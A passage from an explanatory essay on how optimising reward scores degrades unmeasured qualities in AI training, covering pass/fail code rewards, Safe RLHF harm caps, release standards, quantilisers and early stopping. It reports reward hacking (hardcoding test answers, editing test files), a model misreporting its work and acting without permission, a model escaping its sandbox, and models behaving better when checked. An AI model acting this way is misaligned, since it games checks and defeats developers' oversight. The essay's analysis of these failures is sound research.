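|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher score is always better | Yes for the scored quality, none for others | Yes, a higher score | Usually | The scored quality doesn't, but others may sink |
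| Pass or fail | None | Only if something else is rewarded too | Partly | Not because of the pass mark alone |
| Maximum helpfulness under a cap on harm | None | Yes, more helpfulness | Yes, on average | Usually, in theory |
| A safety standard for release | Little | Yes, capability and speed | Partly | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |

### An open-ended score

If a higher score always beats a lower one, the scored quality has no minimum to sink to. The score may still become a poor guide to what people want, but that is the separate problem of measure failure.

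Qualities outside the score earn no credit. If giving some of them up raises the score, they sink towards their lower limits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved. Usually nobody has set those limits as standards, though people's patience can act as one. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and a chatbot's answers start at 200 words and grow by 10 words in each round of training. The developer ignores length until users start to complain, at about 400 words, and then stops the run. By then, brevity has sunk to the lowest level that users will accept.

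This is a good reason to apply the second reading of Goodhart's law to open-ended scores, and it may explain some of the annoying habits of real chatbots. But the threshold existed only because of the complaints. Without them, the answers would have kept getting longer, and a quality that happens to go with a high score, such as correct grammar, would have improved without anyone asking for it. Most qualities that a score doesn't count are neglected rather than held to a minimum.

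### A pass mark

For programming tasks, developers often give a reward of 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Two programs that pass get the same reward, even if one is easy to read and the other is so tangled that it will be hard to change later. Quality beyond passing doesn't increase the reward, so the first condition holds completely.

It doesn't follow that quality will drop. Suppose a model's attempts at a task divide like this:

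| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy code | 30% | 10% |
| Messy code | 20% | 40% |

At first, 40 per cent of the attempts are tidy. If the developer keeps only the attempts that pass and trains the model to match them, 60 per cent will be tidy, because tidy code is more likely to pass. If tidiness had no bearing on passing, the share would stay at 40 per cent. It would fall only if tidy code were less likely to pass. Once every attempt passes, reinforcement learning also stops changing the model, since no attempt scores above the average.

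The theorem about uncounted features does not apply here. With a pass mark, the score changes only at the mark, so more of a counted feature need not raise it. A model that puts less effort into tidiness gains nothing by putting that effort elsewhere.

A length penalty can change this. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. A tidy solution with comments and error checks takes 300 tokens and gets a reward of 0.7, while a bare one takes 200 and gets 0.8. If 60 per cent of the solutions are tidy, the average reward is 0.74. Tidy solutions score below that, so training makes them less common. But if the messy solutions repeat themselves and take 400 tokens, they get only 0.6, and the same penalty makes tidy solutions more common.

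A limit on computing can have a similar effect. If a model is allowed 50 steps and needs 40 to get the tests to pass and another 15 to clean up, it will run out of steps before it finishes cleaning up. With a limit of 100 steps, it could do both. A competing reward, such as one for finishing more tasks in an hour, also gives the model a reason to save effort on each task.

The third condition, control, depends partly on whether the model can see the tests. If a program must pass 20 hidden tests and has a 95 per cent chance of passing each, it will pass all of them only about 36 per cent of the time, assuming independence. To pass all 20 about 90 per cent of the time, it needs a 99.5 per cent chance on each. Hidden tests can therefore push reliability well above what passing any one test requires, but they don't improve readability because they don't check it.

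### Code that passes its tests and fails review

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with an automatic grader that tests each fix. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the fixes had passed the grader.

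The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes approved would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

They said some fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the original problem. Only the first kind of fault is clearly a lack of quality beyond what the pass mark requires. A fix that passes the tests without solving the problem shows that the tests are a poor measure of whether code works, which is closer to the first reading of Goodhart's law.

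Low code quality also doesn't show that pass marks reduced it. To show that, researchers would have to compare the same model's passing code before and after training with a pass/fail reward, but METR compared finished models. Its comparison gives little sign of a decline. Code quality mostly improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, while GPT-5's was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. The gap between the grader and the maintainers may have widened by about 10 percentage points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the trend is not statistically significant among models that were leading when released. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and newer models may do better.

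Other studies of code submitted to real projects by AI agents, which work through tasks on their own, have had mixed results. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents' fixes often duplicated text or added code that was hard to follow, and that the agents whose fixes projects accepted most readily did not consistently write better code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that the changes agents made to try to speed up programs were about as maintainable as people's. About 40 per cent of the agents' changes and 42 per cent of the human ones made the code more complex on average, though the agents' worst cases were worse.

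Acceptance by a project is a rough pass mark. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 agent contributions that projects had not accepted, and traced only 22 per cent of the failures to the code. The most common reason was that reviewers had abandoned the contribution. Failing a test can be misleading too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written to check one particular change can be strict enough to reject a fair solution. In a small check, however, METR found that the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

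*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at fixes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 agent fixes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered a real improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

A model can write poor code that passes its tests without gaming them. Suppose the tests check a sorting program on three particular lists. The model would be gaming them if it wrote a program that stores the three right answers and can't sort anything else, or if it edited the test file so that everything passes. A pass would then no longer mean that the program works. A badly organised program that sorts every list correctly passes legitimately. Developers can often tell the two apart by running new tests that the model has never seen, which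 the working program will pass and the rigged one will fail. But these tests won't show that the working program is hard to maintain.

The evidence so far shows that tests leave out much of what reviewers want, but it doesn't show that pass marks have made code worse. Code could still sink to the least that passes, because users also want speed and low cost, and a model that does less work can offer both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises better results "with fewer output tokens". But it also advertises a cleaner code style. Programmers who have to maintain a model's code notice its quality, so developers have a commercial reason to reward quality even when the tests don't.

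### A cap on harm

Developers want a chatbot to be helpful but not to help people do harm, and these aims sometimes conflict. They can add together a score for each aim, or maximise helpfulness while holding harm below a limit. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the second approach. It trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful, and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful.

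Let *R* be an answer's helpfulness score, *C* its harm score and *d* the highest average harm the developer will allow. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the aim is to

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

where E means the average over the model's answers. The method turns this into a single expression with a **multiplier**, *λ*, which is the weight on harm:

E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*C*] − *d*)

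Training changes the model to increase this expression and adjusts *λ* as it goes. If average harm is above the cap, *λ* rises and harm counts for more in the next round. If harm is below the cap, *λ* falls, though never below zero.

Suppose a model with average harm *h* can reach an average helpfulness of at most 6*h* − *h*². This limit is highest at *h* = 3, where helpfulness is 9. When *h* is below 3, a slightly less cautious model is more helpful, perhaps because it stops refusing reasonable questions about medicines. The developer caps average harm at 2.

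| Weight on harm (*λ*) | Average harm the model settles on | Next change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Rises |
| 1 | 2.5 | Rises |
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 1.5 | Falls |

The process settles only when harm is exactly 2 and helpfulness is 8. The multiplier at that point shows how much helpfulness would increase if the cap were raised slightly, which is about 2 points for each extra point of harm.

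The solution usually sits at the cap because a model below it could become more helpful by becoming slightly more harmful. All three conditions hold: reducing harm below 2 earns no credit, the unused allowance can be traded for helpfulness, and the multiplier moves the average towards the cap. The last row of the table counts most against a margin of safety, because the method gives harm less weight when a model is safer than required. A model that started with a harm of 1 and a helpfulness of 5 would end at 2 and 8. This method is the clearest example of the second reading in AI training.

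But ending at the cap need not be a failure. A model that starts at 3 becomes less harmful, whereas a model trained without a cap would end at 3 wherever it started. If the developer chose 2 because the loss to users from further caution would outweigh the harm it prevented, the model should end up there. The complaint that standards sink to the minimum is justified only if the developer saw 2 as the worst acceptable result and hoped for something better.

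A cap also doesn't always bind. If it were 4, the model would settle at 3 and the multiplier would be zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a version of Safe RLHF's objective that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty can also keep a cautious model below the cap. Suppose the original model has a harm of 0.5, and 2(*h* − 0.5)² stands in for the penalty. The best choice is then about 1.33, below the cap of 2.

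A model can also end up above the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. The paper's alternative requires high confidence that harm is low enough, which in practice calls for a margin. Suppose harm scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the developer tests 100 answers. To be 95 per cent confident that true average harm is no more than 2, she needs a measured average of about 1.18 or less. With 10,000 answers she could allow 1.92, because the estimate is more precise and a smaller margin is enough.

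*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a newer method on a very small language model, keeping the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. In the example above, a maximum of 1 would leave harm at 2.5, above its cap.

No published training run seems to show clearly that harm rises to a cap and stops there. To show this, a developer would have to report the cap and the model's average harm before and after training, ideally measured on questions not used in training. For now, the claim that trained models end at the cap rests on strong mathematics and on the less certain assumption that real training comes close to the mathematical solution.

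A run that ends exactly at the cap might still include very harmful answers, because the limit applies to the average. A model could give 98 answers with a harm score of 0 and two with a score of 100, and still meet a cap of 2. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* describes a later method that places a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average. The measure itself can also fail, because *C* is only the cost model's estimate. If the model learns to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, measured harm will stay at 2 while true harm goes up.

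### A standard for release

A company deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release is in the same position as the manager in the model of effort. Once the AI model meets the standard, the company can keep improving it or spend the time on something else.

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite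 meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company could still release it later.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that its standard had some force, since the company gave up the launch of a more capable product. It is very weak evidence about whether standards sink to the minimum. A company that always aimed to barely pass would sometimes fail and have to shelve a model, but so could a company that aimed far above the standard if a training run went badly. Only models that passed can show whether developers stop at the minimum, and their margin of safety doesn't make headlines. Zeff also describes the decision as rare for a major developer, but we can't tell from that whether most models pass easily or most standards are lax.

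Developers have reasons to stop near the line. A safety margin takes time and computing power that could go into a more capable model or an earlier launch. OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to the news site ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Few customers can tell whether a model passed its safety tests narrowly or easily, so a wider margin may win a developer little extra business. GPT-6.1 Astra is more capable but less honest than the model before it, which looks like an example of this trade-off. However, training a model to work more independently might also make it overstep without anyone having decided to put less effort into safety.

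Some of OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that developers do not always sink to the minimum. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By its own account, OpenAI also goes beyond what the law requires in some of its internal practices (OpenAI, 2026). A developer may stay above the minimum for the same reason as the manager with a large bonus at stake. A model that misbehaves after release can seriously harm the company and others, and no test predicts its behaviour exactly.

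Some standards also get stricter as models improve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds create a different temptation, to keep a model's measured ability just below them. OpenAI did not do this with Astra. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

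A company that retrains a model after it fails a safety test also risks making the test less reliable. Suppose half of the models it trains are safe, and the test passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. A model that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being safe. If the company trains directly on the test, unsafe models may learn to pass too. If 80 per cent of them now pass, and the training has not made any more models safe, the chance drops to 53 per cent. But if the same training also raises the share of safe models from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance returns to 82 per cent. Training on a safety test makes the test less reliable, but it can be worthwhile if it also makes models safer.

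To find out whether release standards pull safety down, outsiders would need a long series of results and a known threshold, as the hospital researchers had, preferably with some results from before the threshold was set. Developers publish some of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, has a section on one kind of deception. The threshold is harder to find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized" before release, and lets the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its safety advisers. Researchers could see hospital trusts clustering at 92 per cent because the threshold was widely known. Under a standard like OpenAI's, a model could barely pass and nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

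## Stopping at good enough as a remedy

If pushing a score too far does harm, an obvious remedy is to stop once the score is high enough. But the stopping point is a minimum threshold, so this remedy for failing measures can encourage performance to sink to the minimum.

A reader's comment on Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) illustrates the benefit and the risk of stopping at good enough, using teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose good teachers' classes average 70 and weak teachers' classes 55. Drilling pupils on likely questions adds 10 marks but leaves them knowing less. If the school pays for every extra mark, both kinds of teacher have a reason to drill. If it pays a fixed bonus for an average of 60, weak teachers still drill, but good teachers who care about their pupils can stop. But a good teacher who cares only about the bonus could let her class slip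 from 70 to 60.

### Taking any option above a level

The economist Herbert Simon described **satisficing** in the 1950s. Someone who satisfices accepts an option that reaches a set level instead of searching for the best one. This saves effort, but the rule doesn't determine which acceptable option she takes.

Suppose a developer accepts any summary that scores above 2.83, the cut-off in the earlier example. If she takes the first such summary that a language model produces, its average quality is 1.68. But the rule would also allow a string of nonsense that a faulty reward model scores at 1,000,000, or a system that saves effort by aiming for 2.84 every time. The cut-off is the same in each case, and the result depends on how the system searches.

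An AI system could even satisfice by building another system that maximises the score, since that is a very effective way to reach a good enough score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) mentions this as an obvious objection to satisficing.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea more narrowly, maximising one quality while holding others to a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged that more than 90 per cent of answers scoring at least −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0 were harmless, so the paper uses −12 as the threshold. The method did 22.3 per cent better on helpfulness than a rival that maximised a weighted mix of both qualities, but it did worse on harmlessness, which it only had to keep above the threshold. The 90 per cent figure also covers all answers above the threshold, and those close to it may be less safe than the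 average. The method still maximises helpfulness without an upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, specifies how to choose among the acceptable options. It starts from an ordinary distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in a given situation. A ***q*-quantiliser** ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top tenth if *q* is 0.1), keeping their relative frequencies the same.

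Let *p*(*a*) be the ordinary probability of action *a*, and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. Actions in the top fraction become 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero (an action on the boundary may fall in between). So *P*(*a*) is never more than *p*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Adding up over all actions gives

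Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level, which is 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01. The method's main attraction is that this bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it. No other method with the same limit on each action's probability can have a higher expected score, because the quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

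Suppose one summary in 100,000 libels somebody, at a cost of 100 units of quality. Ordinary expected harm is then 0.001. If score and quality otherwise behave as in the earlier example, the results are roughly these:

| Top fraction, *q* | Libels, at most | Expected harm, at most | Average quality before harm | Quality less harm, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0 | About 0 |
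| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.38 |

Harm reaches these limits only if the reward model ranks every libellous summary in the top fraction. Under that pessimistic assumption, *q* = 0.01 is the best choice in the table. If the highest-scoring possible summary were libellous, a perfect maximiser would choose it every time, causing harm of 100.

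Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because a summary is at most 100 times as likely to appear in 100 attempts as in one. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a 0.01-quantiliser, with a slightly lower average quality of 1.77. Something close to a quantiliser already exists for language models that can produce many answers with little compute, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

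Quantilising also makes a system less likely to build a maximiser. If people would build one once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000.

All this depends on the ordinary distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, multiplying its harm by 10 may be unacceptable. Carey shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the score may leave out large harms but not large benefits. Suppose that, of every thousand ordinary actions, one has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another has a hidden harm of 1,000. For someone who imitates ordinary behaviour, the two cancel out on average. A 0.1-quantiliser might never choose the beneficial action but choose the harmful one ten times as often, for an expected loss of 10. If hidden harms could only be small, maximising might be better.

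MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If a harm requires a particular combination of two choices, and a quantiliser draws each from the top tenth, the combination can become 100 times as likely, or a million times as likely with six choices.

### Capping the reward

A developer could also keep maximising the score but stop giving credit for increases past the point where it no longer tracks quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call that point the **proxy point** in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, already an old model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One depended on how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other on whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of language quality and diversity as a stand-in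 for the true goal.

As training raised either reward, this average rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues located the peak and trained new models to reach it without going past it, while staying as close as possible to the original model. These models did better than ones trained in the usual way. With thresholds 10 per cent too low, performance improved quickly but levelled off sooner, and with thresholds 10 per cent too high, the models went past the useful range and did worse.

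The best threshold for one reward also depended on the other, so finding the two peaks separately gave worse results than finding them together. The first version of the method needed several training runs to find the peaks. A later version searched for them during a single run, but it still had to use the stand-in for the true goal.

Newer work still needs an independent signal of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with a reward model based on a language model. It found the proxy point by comparing training runs with a more trusted "gold" model and took the most cautious of several estimates. For best-of-*n* and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) introduced HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds how strongly to select before selection starts to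 do harm. HedgeTune also requires an independent signal of quality.

A cap can be useful even if nobody knows the proxy point. Suppose a developer caps rewards between 0 and *B* and penalises KL divergence from the original model with strength *β*. The best model for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. No answer can become more than *e*^(*B*/*β*) times as likely as before. If *B* is 3 and *β* is 1, that limit is about 20 times, so nonsense that the original model writes once in a million attempts would appear at most about 20 times in a million, however highly the faulty reward model scored it. A quantiliser gives the same kind of guarantee. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on the KL divergence itself.

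### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training without changing the reward. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compares Goodhart's law to **overfitting**, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. He argues that pursuing a proxy too efficiently can produce worse results on the real goal than doing nothing. Researchers guard against overfitting by testing the model on examples kept out of training and stopping when those results get worse. He suggests doing something similar elsewhere, for example by leaving little time between a call for research proposals and the deadline, so that applicants can't spend long polishing them.

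*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that quality may start to fall while the score is still rising, so a developer who waits for the score to level off may stop too late. She needs evidence about quality that the training process cannot influence. Fresh human ratings would do, but they are expensive. One stopping time also may not suit every part of a score. If the politeness score stops tracking quality after 1,000 steps and the accuracy score after 5,000, stopping at 1,000 gives up some accuracy, whereas separate caps could limit politeness alone.

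Choosing a model's highest-rated saved version also selects for errors in the ratings, so measuring how good that version is requires a new set of ratings.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* argues that just knowing Goodhart's law exists helps a system stop maximising a score in time. If the score is as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other, the errors cancel out and the system may as well maximise it. But if the system knows that maximising the score would leave people worse off than some default, it can rule out many possible true goals, including the score itself, and aim for something else.

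One reader of Armstrong's post replied that this knowledge alone doesn't tell anyone when to stop. In the earlier example with two features, raising the score helped until the resources ran out and then did harm. Someone who knew the score left out exactly one thing would still need to know how much of the resources remained and how much that thing was worth.

### Is a weaker effect good enough?

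Some alignment researchers object that milder optimisation still selects for errors, only less strongly. In the summaries example, error makes up half of the average score whether the developer keeps the top 1 per cent or the top 50 per cent.

Mild selection can also do about as much damage as strict selection if a developer repeats it enough times. In the earlier example, two rounds of strict selection raised the share of summaries with a false claim from 10 to 94 per cent. If the developer instead keeps the top half each time and retrains the model on those summaries, the share rises to about 18, 32, 54, 79 and 95 per cent over five rounds.

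The reply is that people don't need to remove every error if they can limit the loss. An inflated score may disappoint a developer without harming her, because the summary she chose can still be better than average. She can also stop errors from accumulating by always selecting from the original model's output, which would keep the share of false claims at 18 per cent.

I find this reply convincing for summaries but much less so for catastrophes. A limit of 100 times the ordinary harm is reassuring if the harm is a clumsy sentence. But if ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantiliser could cause one in every 10,000, or 100 disasters over a million decisions instead of one. So the case for mild optimisation depends on how bad the worst ordinary actions are and how often the system acts.

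### Keeping the minimum from becoming the norm

An answer that is good enough for the score can easily fall short on qualities the score doesn't measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) makes a before-and-after comparison, which the studies of AI-written code lacked. It trained a small language model to follow instructions that a program can check. The model's score for following them rose from 22 to 41, but the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and their average length from 485 to 152.

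The paper's remedy adds a bonus for answers whose probability under the original model is neither too low nor too high. With this bonus, quality was 4.01, slightly above its original level. Without the lower limit it fell to 2.16, and without the upper limit it fell to 3.51. However, the score for following instructions rose only to 29, so the bonus eliminated about two thirds of the gain that the training was meant to produce.

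**Graded credit** gives a performer some reason to go beyond the required level. A plain cap removes that reason, and Wang and colleagues found that it can also remove most of the benefit of selection. With one method of steering a model's answers, the average reward was 2.95 before steering, 3.10 with the ordinary reward and 2.96 with a capped one. It was 3.37 when credit rose gradually around a threshold suited to each question. With another method, the cap did slightly better than the ordinary reward, but graded credit was again best. These averages come from the same reward model that guided the answers, so the gains could still reflect reward hacking. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the graded-credit answers at least as good as those from the ordinary reward about two thirds of the time.

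Extra credit also puts pressure on the measure used to award it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. In the instruction-following experiment, a direct bonus for likely answers made the answers more than three times as long and reduced their quality to 1.91.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits this risk by giving extra credit only to correct answers and capping that credit. For code, a developer might give 1 point for passing the tests and up to 0.2 more for readability, but nothing for readable code that fails. If comments raise the readability score too much, the model may still add them until it earns the full 0.2. After that, making the code more readable earns nothing extra, so the cap creates a new level at which the model can stop.

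A developer can also check quality separately, without rewarding the result, as the survey of emergency patients checked hospitals' official figures. Such checks cost money and may miss small declines. If the share of satisfied users falls from 90 to 85 per cent, she needs roughly 400 ratings from before the fall and 400 from after it to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing it from luck. A model that detects the check may behave better during it than elsewhere. Each time she changes the training score because a check went badly, the check influences training a little, so she needs new questions or new raters from time to time.
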